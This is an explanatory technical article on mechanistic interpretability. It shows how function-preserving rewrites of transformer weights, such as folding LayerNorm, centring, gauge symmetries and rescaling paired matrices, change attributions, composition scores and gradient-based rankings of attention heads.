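# How mathematically equivalent breakdowns of a neural network give different explanations of its behaviour

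## What it means to break a model into parts, and when two breakdowns are equivalent

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour through its internal parts. Researchers usually credit particular parts with particular effects, such as copying a name from earlier in the text or raising the probability of a French word. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They pointed out that many equivalent formulas describe the same network, and that the one a computer runs fastest is unlikely to be the easiest for a person to read. Much of what they learned about small models came from rewriting the mathematics without changing the output.

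A decomposition is a way of writing a model's weights, activations or output as a combination of parts. Two decompositions can reproduce the same output for every input but attribute the model's behaviour to different parts. The choice between them is then a convention, because the model's behaviour does not determine it. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same under every rewrite being considered. Telling conventions from invariants takes some algebra, which starts from the structure of a language model.

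### The transformer as a sum

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one. The standard architecture is the transformer, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe as a series of additions. The model looks up a vector for each token, the embedding. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. The running total at a token position is the residual stream, and after the last layer it equals

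x_final = x_0 + Σ_c f_c

where x_0 is the embedding and f_c is the vector that component c has written. The components here are attention heads and MLP layers.

An attention head moves information between positions. Its query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K turn the vectors at positions i and j into a query q_i = W_Q x_i and a key k_j = W_K x_j, and their dot product sets how strongly position i attends to position j. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides by their sum, which gives attention weights A_ij that add up to one. The value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O determine what the head carries across:

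A_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d_k)

f_head(i) = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

with d_k the length of the query vector. Efficient code stacks the results of all heads in a layer and multiplies once by a large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and so recovered a plain sum, in which every head adds its own vector. Their formulas also show that W_Q and W_K matter only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K, and W_V and W_O only through W_O W_V.

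An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix W_in, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix W_out. Each number after the nonlinear step is the activation of a neuron, and the layer's output is again a sum of every neuron's activation times the direction in which that neuron writes. If there were no nonlinear step, one could rotate the numbers between the two matrices, undo the rotation in W_out, and get the same result. The nonlinear step stops the rotation from cancelling, and Ferrando and colleagues give this as the reason to expect individual neurons to mean something. No such function acts on the separate coordinates of the residual stream, so this reason doesn't apply to its basis (the set of directions along which one splits a vector into coordinates).

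Before each layer reads from the stream, and once more before the final output, a normalization step rescales the vector. LayerNorm computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of x, γ and β are a learned scale and bias, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute, leaves out the mean:

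RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x_1² + … + x_d²) / d)

Ignoring γ and β, LayerNorm turns (1, 3) into (−1, 1), and RMSNorm turns it into roughly (0.45, 1.34). The two give the same result on a vector whose mean is zero, so LayerNorm is equivalent to subtracting the mean and then applying RMSNorm. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) uses this equivalence to replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm, without changing the output, wherever LayerNorm directly follows a linear layer.

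Finally, the unembedding matrix W_U converts the normalized x_final into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change these probabilities. A component that raises every logit by five therefore contributes five to the correct token's logit without affecting the prediction. This is one reason researchers often explain the difference between two logits instead.

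### Three measures of credit

Direct logit attribution splits a final logit into one term per component. If u_t is the row of W_U for token t, component c receives

DLA_c(t) = u_t · [γ ⊙ (f_c − μ(f_c))] / σ(x_final)

where μ(f_c) is the mean of the coordinates of f_c. Together with the embedding's term and a constant from β, these terms add up to the logit exactly. The catch is the divisor σ, which depends on all the components together. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) follows the usual practice and freezes σ at the value it took in the actual run, although a real change to f_c would move it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, got rid of the problem by getting rid of LayerNorm. They removed it from every model in the GPT-2 family, OpenAI's language models of 2019, and in the altered models direct logit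 attribution gives each component's exact direct effect. For GPT-2 XL the price was a rise of about 0.03 in cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of prediction error.

Ablation intervenes on the model. One replaces a component's output with a reference value, reruns the rest, and records how far some measure M (a logit, say, or accuracy on a task) has moved:

zero ablation: Δ_zero(c) = M(original run) − M(run with f_c replaced by 0)

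mean ablation: Δ_mean(c) = M(original run) − M(run with f_c replaced by its average over a reference dataset)

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation deletes both parts, while mean ablation deletes only the deviation. Suppose a head writes 10 along some direction on average and 10.5 on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes 10.5 and mean ablation 0.5, so the two can easily lead to different conclusions about whether the head matters. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, warns that zero ablation often gives noisy results because it can disrupt the model in ways that never occur naturally.

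Unlike direct logit attribution, ablation also captures the effects a component has through later ones, because every later layer recomputes its output from the altered stream. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note from Columbia University, warns against reading too much into the sum for x_final. The sum is exact, but changing one term changes the later terms nonlinearly. Even a network without residual connections is a sum of its layers' outputs in this sense, with weight one on the last layer and zero on the rest, and nobody would expect that sum to help predict the effect of an intervention. This objection doesn't apply to direct logit attribution, which only splits the final sum as it stands.

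### One activation, several bases

The credit each part of an activation gets can depend on a convention. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the next part of the model adds its coordinates with weights (1, 1). The result is 3 + 4 = 7, and it seems natural to credit the first coordinate with 3 and the second with 4.

We can also describe the same activation in a rotated basis, with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Its coordinates become 0.6×3 + 0.8×4 = 5 and −0.8×3 + 0.6×4 = 0. The same rotation changes the reading weights to 1.4 and −0.2. The result is 5×1.4 + 0×(−0.2) = 7, as before, but the first coordinate now contributes all of it.

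An experiment will not decide between the two accounts. Setting the first coordinate to zero lowers the result by 3 in the original basis and by 7 in the rotated basis, so each ablation confirms the decomposition used to choose it. The rotated basis is also not the only one in which a single coordinate accounts for the full 7. A third basis does the same, with its first direction along the reading weights (1, 1) instead of (0.6, 0.8).

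Stretching a coordinate has a different effect. If we multiply the first coordinate by ten and divide its reading weight by ten, the activation becomes (30, 4) and the weights become (0.1, 1), but the two contributions are still 3 and 4. This reverses the order of the coordinates when they are ranked by activation size, but not when they are ranked by contribution. Whether a convention matters therefore depends on the quantity one reports. Ruling out some bases requires a fixed feature of the computation, such as the nonlinear step in an MLP.

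### Four grades of equivalence

Researchers use "equivalent" for relations that vary widely in strictness. The strictest is the function-preserving rewrite, which changes the weights but leaves the output the same for every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write it as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all weights θ and all inputs x, where g is the change. Examples include folding a normalization layer's scale and bias into the neighbouring weights, rescaling an attention head's paired matrices, and rotating the residual stream.

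For this grade, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a quantity that changes under such a rewrite is a property of the parameterization and cannot be a property of the model's function. One can object that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the geometry of those weights is a fact about the trained model. They grant this, but reply that the fact is then about those weights and the training that produced them, and that anyone making a more general claim has to show that the fact recurs across random seeds and training runs. That seems right, and it still allows researchers to study a single model as long as they limit their claims to that model.

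In a looser form of equivalence, the weights stay the same but one activation or output is divided into different terms, as in the first rotation above. One example is dividing a logit among components when the final normalization rescales all of them. Another is choosing either neurons or learned features as the units of a circuit (a subset of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour). Learned features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, so they add up to the exact activation only when an error term is included. A third example is attention, where a head's output mixes value vectors using weights that add up to one. If one of those vectors is a weighted average of the others on some prompt, different attention weights can produce the same output for that prompt, though they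 may not for other prompts.

Changing the reference value can also shift credit, even when the activation and its basis stay the same. Relative to (0, 0), the activation (3, 4) raises the result from 0 to 7, and the coordinates get credits of 3 and 4. The result is also 0 at (1, −1), so relative to that reference the increase is still 7, but the credits are 2 and 5. A reference with a different result would change the total as well as the shares. Choosing what replaces an ablated component means choosing a reference value, and so does choosing a baseline for credit to input features.

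In the weakest grade of equivalence, two explanations pass the same tests. They may describe different mechanisms and share only a score on a particular set of prompts. Zhao and colleagues define a similarly loose relation among weights, in which a change has to preserve only the average of a function over a data distribution. In their example of a linear model, changing the weights without changing the prediction for the average input also keeps the average signed error the same, even though individual predictions change. A circuit's average score can hide disagreements in much the same way. A better experiment may distinguish two explanations that pass the same tests, but no test of outputs can distinguish two sets of weights that compute the same function.

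### How much freedom attention leaves

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, set out to find every function-preserving rewrite that attention allows. ("Gauge" is a physicist's word for redundancy in a description.) For any head, take an invertible matrix Λ, multiply W_Q by it, and multiply W_K by its inverse transpose. The product that sets the attention scores survives:

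(Λ W_Q)ᵀ (Λ⁻ᵀ W_K) = W_Qᵀ Λᵀ Λ⁻ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

Similarly, one can multiply W_V by any invertible matrix M and W_O by its inverse, since W_O M⁻¹ M W_V = W_O W_V. Both this matrix and the query-key one can be chosen separately for each head in every layer, and the heads within a layer can be reordered. Some sources disagree about which query-key matrices are allowed. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) lists only rotations and reflections because it uses the same matrix for queries and keys. Using the inverse transpose for one of them allows any invertible matrix.

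Zhao and colleagues list these operations too. Wang and Wang prove that there are no others for standard multi-head attention, assuming that the projection matrices have full column rank and the heads meet a condition called attention controllability. One step of the proof shows that equivalent weights must produce the same attention weights, up to a reordering of heads. This doesn't rule out swapping attention weights on a single prompt, because the theorem requires outputs to match on all inputs.

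Newer architectures leave less freedom. Llama and Qwen, for example, use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each pair of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score for tokens x and y at distance τ becomes xᵀ W_Qᵀ R(τ) W_K y, where R(τ) is the combined rotation, and a rewrite has to preserve this score at every distance. Yao and colleagues show that preserving it at distance zero requires the same inverse-transpose pairing as before, and that preserving it at the other distances requires the matrix to commute with every R(τ). If each pair rotates at its own speed, the only matrices that commute with them all rotate and scale each pair separately. Wang and Wang's companion paper, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (2026), gives the reduction as d_k² dimensions to d_k per head, or 4,096 to 64 for a head with 64-dimensional queries.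 Rotary embeddings don't reduce the value-output freedom, but sharing keys and values among groups of heads does, because all heads in a group must then share one rotation, according to *GaugeQuant* (2026).

Wang and Wang count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters, or about one per cent of the parameter count. Their group contains a factor for each attention head and none for the residual stream. This is consistent with their count, since a model of this size typically has 12 layers of 12 heads, each with 64-dimensional queries and values, which gives 2 × 12 × 12 × 64² = 1,179,648. van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, gets the same number for the heads of GPT-2 and adds 293,761 dimensions for rotations of the residual stream, for a total of 1,473,409. These rotations have to preserve the direction (1, 1, …, 1) because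 LayerNorm subtracts the mean. They would also alter the MLP weights, which Wang and Wang's group leaves unchanged. The "complete" in Wang and Wang's title is therefore best read as complete for attention heads, with the basis of the residual stream taken as given.

Wang and Wang tested the rewrites on pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Transformations inside the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, and transformations outside it produced large errors. The first result is a direct check of the algebra. The second is weaker support for completeness, because an untested transformation outside the group might also preserve the outputs, and ruling that out depends on the proof.

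The quantities that stay the same under every rewrite in the group are the useful ones for interpretability. A head's attention weights and the vector it outputs depend only on the products W_Qᵀ W_K and W_O W_V, so direct logit attribution and ablation of a whole head give the same results under all these rewrites. The length of a key vector and the size of W_V can change.

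## Folding normalization and biases into the weights of GPT-2

Many analyses of GPT-2 use weights that differ from the ones OpenAI released, because researchers loaded the model with TransformerLens, an open-source library for recording and editing a model's activations. The library's older loading function rewrote the weights by default, which simplified the algebra without changing the model's predictions. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, warn researchers who study weights through the library that the weights may not be the original ones.

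Version 3.0 of TransformerLens reversed the default in April 2026. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, explains that the new loader keeps the weights as they come from HuggingFace, the platform that hosts most open models. A separate call, enable_compatibility_mode(), applies the old processing. Version 4.0.0, released in September 2026, removed the older loader. Someone who moves an old analysis to the new loader and forgets the extra call will be analysing different weights, even though the model's predictions are the same.

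### Four rewrites and their conditions

Let C be the matrix that subtracts the mean from a vector's coordinates, and D_γ the diagonal matrix with the normalization scale γ on its diagonal. LayerNorm is then D_γ C x / σ + β, and a linear layer that reads from it computes

W LN(x) + b = (W D_γ C)(x / σ) + (W β + b)

The library stores W D_γ C as the new weight matrix and W β + b as the new bias. The normalization layer then only subtracts the mean and divides by σ. The output stays the same because W and D_γ are fixed, so they can be multiplied in advance, and C has no effect on a vector whose mean is already zero. The divisor σ depends on the input, so it can't be moved into the weights.

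RMSNorm has no bias and doesn't subtract a mean, so only its scale can be folded, and the new matrix is W D_γ. TransformerLens' function reference, *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, says users should turn off bias folding and centring for such models. OLMo 2 normalizes a layer's output instead of its input, so no linear layer directly follows the scale to absorb it. The loader's source code, in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), switches folding off for OLMo 2 and for mixture-of-experts models. TransformerLens' developers also advise against processing the weights at reduced numerical precision, where rounding can break an identity that holds in exact arithmetic.

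The next rewrite centres everything that writes to the residual stream. It replaces each output matrix W_out with C W_out and each bias b_out with C b_out, and it treats the embeddings the same way. Every component that reads the stream in GPT-2 first subtracts the mean, so removing the part along (1, 1, …, 1) in advance changes nothing downstream. It would change the results in a model with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean.

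Centring changes the lengths of vectors in the residual stream. The vector (1, 3) has length 3.16, and its centred version (−1, 1) has length 1.41, so a plot of how the stream grows from layer to layer depends on whether the researcher centred the weights. There is a good argument for plotting the centred length, because it equals √d times σ, the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by.

The library also centres the unembedding by subtracting the average row ū of W_U, taken over the whole vocabulary, from every row u_t. This lowers every logit by the same amount, ū · LN(x), so the softmax probabilities stay the same. The probabilities can change, however, in models that cap their logits before the softmax, for example with 10·tanh(z/10). Under that cap, logits of 10 and 8 become 7.6 and 6.6, a gap of about 1. If centring first lowers both by 9, the cap turns them into 1.0 and −1.0, a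 gap of about 2. The older loader does not centre the unembedding of such models.

*TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, a page of the TransformerLens documentation, warns that a processed model's logits will not match HuggingFace's. The mismatch comes from centring the unembedding. The page attributes it to folding, but by the algebra above, folding preserves every logit up to rounding. A user who needs both folded weights and the original logits can leave the centring option off.

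The last rewrite concerns the bias b_V that an attention head adds to its values. If x̂_j is the normalized vector at position j, the head outputs

f_head(i) = Σ_j A_ij W_O (W_V x̂_j + b_V) = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x̂_j + (Σ_j A_ij) W_O b_V

The attention weights add up to one, so the last term is the constant W_O b_V, whatever the head attends to. The library sets b_V to zero and adds the constants of all heads to the layer's output bias:

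b_O' = b_O + Σ_h W_O^h b_V^h

By this point b_V also contains W_V β, from folding the LayerNorm bias. GPT-Neo has no value biases of its own, and the library creates them to hold this term. The full constant that leaves head h is therefore

k_h = W_O^h (W_V^h β + b_V^h)

If the weights at position i add up to a number s_i other than 1, the head contributes s_i k_h, which a fixed bias can't reproduce because s_i can vary between positions. This happens in attention variants that put an extra term in the softmax denominator. An experimenter can also cause it in GPT-2 by setting one attention weight to zero without rescaling the rest. In the raw model, this removes a share A_ij of the constant k_h along with the token's own contribution, while the processed model keeps all of k_h.

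### What a neuron reads

A neuron with reading weights (1, 1) appears to weigh both coordinates equally. Suppose the normalization before it has scale γ = (3, 1), and two earlier components write along (1, 0) and (0, 1). (I omit centring because in two dimensions it would leave only one direction.) The cosine between the reading weights and each component's write direction is 1/√2, or 0.71. Folding γ into the reading weights changes them to (3, 1) without changing the neuron's activation on any input, but the cosines become 3/√10 = 0.95 and 1/√10 = 0.32.

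The folded cosines describe the neuron better. With σ held fixed, adding one unit along the first axis changes the neuron's input three times as much as adding one unit along the second. The raw cosine doesn't reflect this difference because it compares a vector from before the scale is applied with one from after. Both *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) therefore fold and centre the weights before comparing neurons by cosine.

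The cosines of 0.95 and 0.32 still depend on whether we count the scale with the reader or the writers. The effects of 3 and 1 are the same either way, because they describe the whole path from writer to neuron, but a cosine divides them by the lengths of the two vectors. If we count the scale with the writers, they become (3, 0) and (0, 1), and both cosines are 0.71 again, so the cosine is not an invariant. There is still a good practical reason to count the scale with the reader, since every reading layer has its own γ, whereas a component writes one vector for all later layers.

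### Composition scores between heads

The same issue arises for whole attention heads. Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score to measure how well the output of an earlier head lines up with what a later head reads:

C(R, W) = ‖R W‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. W is the earlier head's product W_O W_V. R is the later head's W_Qᵀ W_K if the signal enters through the keys, W_Kᵀ W_Q if it enters through the queries, and W_O W_V if it enters through the values. A score of zero means that the later head reads nothing the earlier head writes. For two vectors, the score is the absolute value of their cosine similarity. The score depends only on these products, so the previous section's rewrites inside a head don't change it.

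Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, applies the score, C², to every pair of writer and reader in seven models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B, including neurons, embeddings and the unembedding. If writers and readers had random orientations, C² would average exactly 1/d, so all pairs share the same baseline. Depending on the model, 70 to 89 per cent of head pairs lie more than two standard deviations from it. In GPT-2 small, Wang keeps 1,051 of 28,512 possible head-to-head connections as unusually strong and sorts the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's main induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Ablating that community removes 94.7 per cent of the model's gain from repeated text, compared with a median of 1.9 per cent for random sets of heads with the same size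 and layer distribution.

Wang folds and centres the weights first. For a connection through the keys, the matrices become

R' = C D_γ W_Qᵀ W_K D_γ C and W' = C W_O W_V D_γ' C

with γ the scale in front of the later head and γ' the scale in front of the earlier one. Wang writes that centring the writers changes no score, since the C inside every reader already removes the same component. That holds for the numerator only. The denominator contains the writer's norm, which centring can shrink. A neuron that writes (2, 1, 0) writes (1, 0, −1) after centring, so its length falls from 2.24 to 1.41 and all its scores rise by 58 per cent. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions the rise for a randomly oriented vector would be under a tenth of a per cent, so this should matter only for components that write unusually strongly along (1, 1, …, 1).

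Folding the scale matters much more. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed composition scores for GPT-2 small with the original and the processed weights, and drew the 20 strongest connections of each type: through the queries, the keys and the values. Only 16 of the 60 connections appear in both versions, with one through the queries, four through the keys and 11 through the values. Across all 10,296 pairs of heads, the correlation between the original and processed scores is as low as 0.546 for one type of pairing. The model computes the same probabilities in both cases, so a diagram of which heads communicate most strongly can change almost completely while the model's behaviour stays the same.

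They do not explain why query and key weights are affected more than value weights, even though all three receive the same normalized input. This may be partly because the scale enters W_Qᵀ W_K on both sides, as the formula for R' shows, but enters W_O W_V only once.

The choice also affects what the map appears to show. With the original weights, the strongest connections between distant layers all run through the values, while with processed weights they also run through the queries and keys. Wang finds that communication is long-range, with 6.4 per cent of head pairs one layer apart linked, against 12.5 per cent of pairs eleven layers apart. Wang compares each pair only with others at the same distance, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a map of the original weights might look less long-range.

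Processed weights are the better input for this score because the path from one head to the next passes through γ, which the raw product leaves out. The denominator is still a matter of convention, as it was for the neuron. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between R and W leaves their product unchanged but can change the two norms, and therefore the score.

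Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the size of the weights. It compares the 64-dimensional subspace that one head writes to with the one that another head reads from, and adds up the squared cosines of the angles between them, so identical subspaces score 64 and orthogonal ones score zero. Of its 60 strongest connections, 57 remain after processing. But a stable measure can still be inaccurate, and Wang's objection to the kernel is that it gives a direction a head barely uses as much weight as one it uses heavily. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, the composition score was slightly better than the kernel at identifying pairs of heads with the same function when comparing weights of the same type. Its average ROC-AUC, the chance that a matching pair outscores a non-matching one, was 0.804, against 0.781 for the kernel.

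### Ablating a head with a constant output

The value-bias rewrite moves credit differently, by changing what counts as the head's output. Suppose a head contributes 2.5 along some direction on the current prompt, of which 2 comes from the constant k_h and 0.5 from the tokens it attends to. Over a reference dataset, the token part averages 0.2.

Zero ablation removes 2.5 in the raw model but 0.5 in the processed model, where the constant is part of the layer's bias instead of the head's output. Mean ablation replaces 2.5 with 2.2 in the raw model and 0.5 with 0.2 in the processed one, a change of 0.3 in both. The two residual streams are then identical except along (1, 1, …, 1), which doesn't affect any layer, so the ablation has the same effect on all later layers. The two models also agree when the head's output is replaced with its output on another prompt, for the same reason.

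Unlike the rewrites in Wang and Wang's group, moving a value bias changes the head's output vector. A large effect from zero ablation may therefore be weak evidence of what the head does with its input, since zero-ablating a head that wrote only k_h would also have a large effect. The developers of TransformerLens justify the rewrite on the grounds that the constant has the same effect on the layer's output whichever head holds it. Wang used mean ablation for the community of 30 heads, so the 94.7 per cent doesn't depend on where the value biases are placed.

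### Are attributions from raw weights wrong?

The documentation page on compatibility mode recommends processing the weights before direct logit attribution, on the grounds that raw weights "produce different (wrong) attributions". The TransformerLens migration guide also lists direct logit attribution among the analyses that may depend on processed weights. The algebra supports a narrower claim than the one on the documentation page.

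The correct credit for component c is u_t · D_γ C f_c / σ, where γ is now the scale of the final normalization. Folding replaces u_t with C D_γ u_t, and the dot product of this vector with f_c, divided by σ, gives the same credit. A researcher with raw weights who applies the scale and subtracts the mean therefore gets the same answer as one with folded weights. The error comes from taking the dot product of f_c with the raw u_t and skipping the normalization. For example, if u_t = (1, 1) and γ = (3, 1), this gives equal credit to components that write (1, 0) and (0, 1), although the first adds three times as much to the logit when mean subtraction is left out. According to a warning in the source code, the unembedding directions are misleading without folding because the normalization scale changes the map from the stream to the logits.

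Some attributions differ even when the calculation with raw weights includes the scale and the mean subtraction. The table compares that calculation with the full default processing.

| Measurement | Raw and processed weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credit of a neuron or MLP layer for a logit difference | Agree | The scale and centring give the same product |
| Credit of a whole attention layer, bias included, for a logit difference | Agree | The constants stay within the layer |
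| Credit of one head for a logit difference | Can differ | k_h moves to the layer's bias |
| Credit of any component for a single logit | Can differ | Centring the unembedding removes the component's average effect on all logits |
| Mean ablation of a head, measured by probabilities | Agree | The altered streams match in every direction that a layer reads |
| Zero ablation of a head, measured by probabilities | Can differ | k_h survives only in the processed model |

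Processing changes how much credit each component gets for a single logit, mostly for the better. A component that raises every logit equally has no effect on the prediction, and it gets no credit in the processed model. It also gets no credit in the original model if we measure the difference between two logits instead of a single logit.

For a single head's share of a logit difference, neither version is wrong. The raw version credits the head with everything it writes, and the processed version credits it only with what depends on the tokens it reads. For tokens a and b, the gap between them is

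(u_a − u_b) · D_γ C k_h / σ

Only σ in this expression depends on the prompt, so a researcher can compute k_h once per head from the raw weights. If σ was recorded in the original analysis, they can then convert a result from one convention to the other without rerunning the model.

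## Rescaling paired weights and the ranking of attention heads

Researchers often treat an attention head as important if its weights have large gradients, meaning that the loss (the model's prediction error) changes quickly as those weights change. But gradients depend on how the weights are written, even in a model that nobody has folded or centred, as an example with only two weights can show.

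If y = b·a·x with a = 2 and b = 3, then y = 6x. At x = 1, the derivative of y with respect to a is b = 3, and the derivative with respect to b is a = 2, so a appears to matter more. Multiplying a by ten and dividing b by ten leaves the output at 6x for every x, but the derivatives at x = 1 become 0.3 and 20, so b appears to matter far more. Each weight's derivative there equals the other weight, so the comparison reflects how the factor of 6 is split between them.

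Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, showed that paired weights in attention heads can also be rescaled without changing the function the model computes, and measured how much this changes the choice of heads to remove.

### Opposite effects on the two gradients

Multiply a head's query matrix by a positive number c and divide its key matrix by c. This is the simplest of the rewrites that Wang and Wang catalogued, with Λ equal to c times the identity, and it leaves every logit the same as long as any query and key biases scale along with their matrices. But a change of size ε in the new query matrix amounts to a change of only ε/c in the old one. By the chain rule, the gradients of the loss L become

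∇L(W_Q') = c⁻¹ ∇L(W_Q) and ∇L(W_K') = c ∇L(W_K)

The value and output matrices can be rescaled in the same way, by multiplying W_V by c and dividing W_O by c. The query-key rescaling also works with rotary position embeddings. If several query heads share one key matrix, they must also share one c.

### Why any ranking is possible

A common raw score for a head combines the sizes of its two gradients. If p and q are the squared norms of the query and key gradients in the original weights, the score after rescaling is

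S(c) = √(p/c² + q c²)

Kim proves that rescaling can put the heads' scores in any order without changing the model's predictions, provided that each head can have its own scale and both of its gradients are nonzero.

As c varies, S(c) takes every value from its minimum, √(2√(pq)), upward without limit. To produce a chosen ranking, one gives the lowest-ranked head a target above the largest of the heads' minimums, gives each other head a slightly larger target than the head ranked below it, and solves a quadratic equation for each c.

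Suppose head A has gradients of size 3 and 4, for a score of 5, and head B has two gradients of size 1, for a score of about 1.41. Setting c = 10 for head B raises its score to about 10, twice that of head A. Rescaling head A alone could not reverse the ranking, because its score cannot fall below √24, or about 4.9.

Kim applied the construction to DistilBERT, a small text model with 12 heads per layer. Scales between 0.159 and 4.53 exactly reversed the ranking of the heads in one layer. No prediction changed, and every logit changed by less than 0.00001.

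A researcher who uses this score to keep the top three heads, or remove the bottom three, could therefore end up choosing any three. The gradients are correct derivatives in every version, but they measure sensitivity to particular weights, which the function doesn't determine.

### How much the choice of heads changes in practice

The theorem allows someone to choose scales that target a particular ranking, but Kim's main experiment used fixed scales. The experiment tested classifiers built from four pretrained text models (DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) and fine-tuned on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Each of the 66 comparisons covered either the query-key or the value-output pairs in one layer, with scales from 0.125 to 10 across the 12 heads. Kim checked that the predictions were identical before comparing the gradients.

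In the median comparison, the top three heads before and after rescaling had one head in common, an overlap of 1/3. Two sets of three heads drawn at random from 12 would overlap by 1/4 on average, so the observed overlap was only slightly above chance. This is roughly the result to expect from the algebra when the scales are this extreme. The median was also 1/3 for GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and an image classifier, and 1/2 for TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters.

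Rescaling also matters for private training, which caps the size of each example's gradient to limit how much that example can change the model. In the median comparison, 20.8 per cent of examples exceeded the cap with one version of the weights but not the other.

Pruning heads by different rankings can produce models that behave differently. Kim ranked all 144 heads of a model together and removed the lowest 15 per cent, or 22 heads. The largest gap in accuracy came from an ELECTRA model that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The lists from the original and rescaled weights shared 18 of the 22 heads. Accuracy fell from 95.18 per cent to 50.92 per cent after pruning by one list, and to 94.84 per cent after pruning by the other.

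Pruning the heads on the list from the original weights reduced the ELECTRA model's accuracy to 50.92 per cent. That list included every head in the final layer, whereas the list from the rescaled weights left out two of them. Kim also recorded 50.92 per cent for a DistilBERT model before any fine-tuning on this task, so the pruned ELECTRA model was probably no longer distinguishing between the sentences.

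### Mild scales and the imbalance in real models

Kim repeated the tests with scales between 0.5 and 2, since one can object that nobody multiplies a head's weights by ten. On DistilBERT, the average overlap of the top three heads was 0.787 with these mild scales and 0.512 with the full range. For RoBERTa on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, mild scaling of the value-output pairs still produced two pruned models whose accuracies differed by 17.89 percentage points. Mild scaling also changed the list of heads on the film-review task, but there the accuracies differed by less than one point.

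Kim measured how unbalanced the pairs are in eight public checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights) by calculating the c that would give the two matrices of each pair equal norms. All the values lay between 0.837 and 1.077. The value-output pairs were the less balanced of the two kinds, and the most uneven had norms in a ratio of 1.43. Fine-tuning DistilBERT for three epochs (passes through the data) hardly changed the balance. Kim relates this to the known result that gradient descent with very small steps conserves the difference between the squared norms of two such matrices. Pairs that start out small and balanced therefore tend to keep similar norms.

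Even the mild scales are much stronger than the natural imbalance, since doubling one matrix and halving the other changes the ratio of their norms by a factor of four. Kim's guidance treats a decision that changes under mild scales as one that ordinary variation could change, which is a stronger claim than those tests support.

In another experiment, which gives more direct evidence, Kim pruned RoBERTa on MRPC in four rounds, removing 28 heads in all. Accuracy ended at 89.22 per cent with the original weights and 88.24 per cent with balanced ones. The two versions differ only in the natural imbalance of the model's value-output pairs, so that imbalance must have changed the choice of at least one head to remove. The balanced version got four fewer of the 408 test examples right, a much smaller gap than in the ELECTRA case.

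Larger imbalances can arise when other software has already changed the model's weights. Kim points to quantization methods, which store weights at lower precision and often rescale neighbouring matrices first to make their ranges more even. If someone then ranks heads by raw gradients, the ranking will depend on scales that were set for quantization.

### Scores that survive rescaling

Kim offers four remedies, and the two-weight example illustrates three of them. The path-normalized score multiplies the norm of each weight matrix by the norm of its gradient. In the example, both weights score 2 × 3 = 6 before the rewrite and 20 × 0.3 = 6 after it, because the rewrite divides each weight's gradient by the same factor that multiplies the weight. Computing this score requires only the gradients that a raw score already uses.

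Canonical balancing rescales each pair so that its two matrices have the same norm, then takes ordinary gradients. In the example, both weights become √6 (about 2.45), whichever version one starts from. Researchers can therefore keep using an existing score, though the choice of equal norms is itself a convention.

The quotient-space score measures sensitivity to the product of the two matrices. In the example, it asks how y changes with ab, and the answer at x = 1 is 1 in both versions. For matrices B and A with product BA, let Z be the gradient of the loss with respect to that product. The score is

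‖Π_B Z + Z Π_A − Π_B Z Π_A‖

where Π_B and Π_A project onto the column space of B and the row space of A. The projections remove the part of Z that no small change to A or B could act on. Kim proves that the score is the same after any invertible mixing of the coordinates between B and A, as well as after rescaling. It requires a loss that depends on the two matrices only through their product. With rotary embeddings, that holds for values and outputs but not for queries and keys, whose scores involve a different product at each distance.

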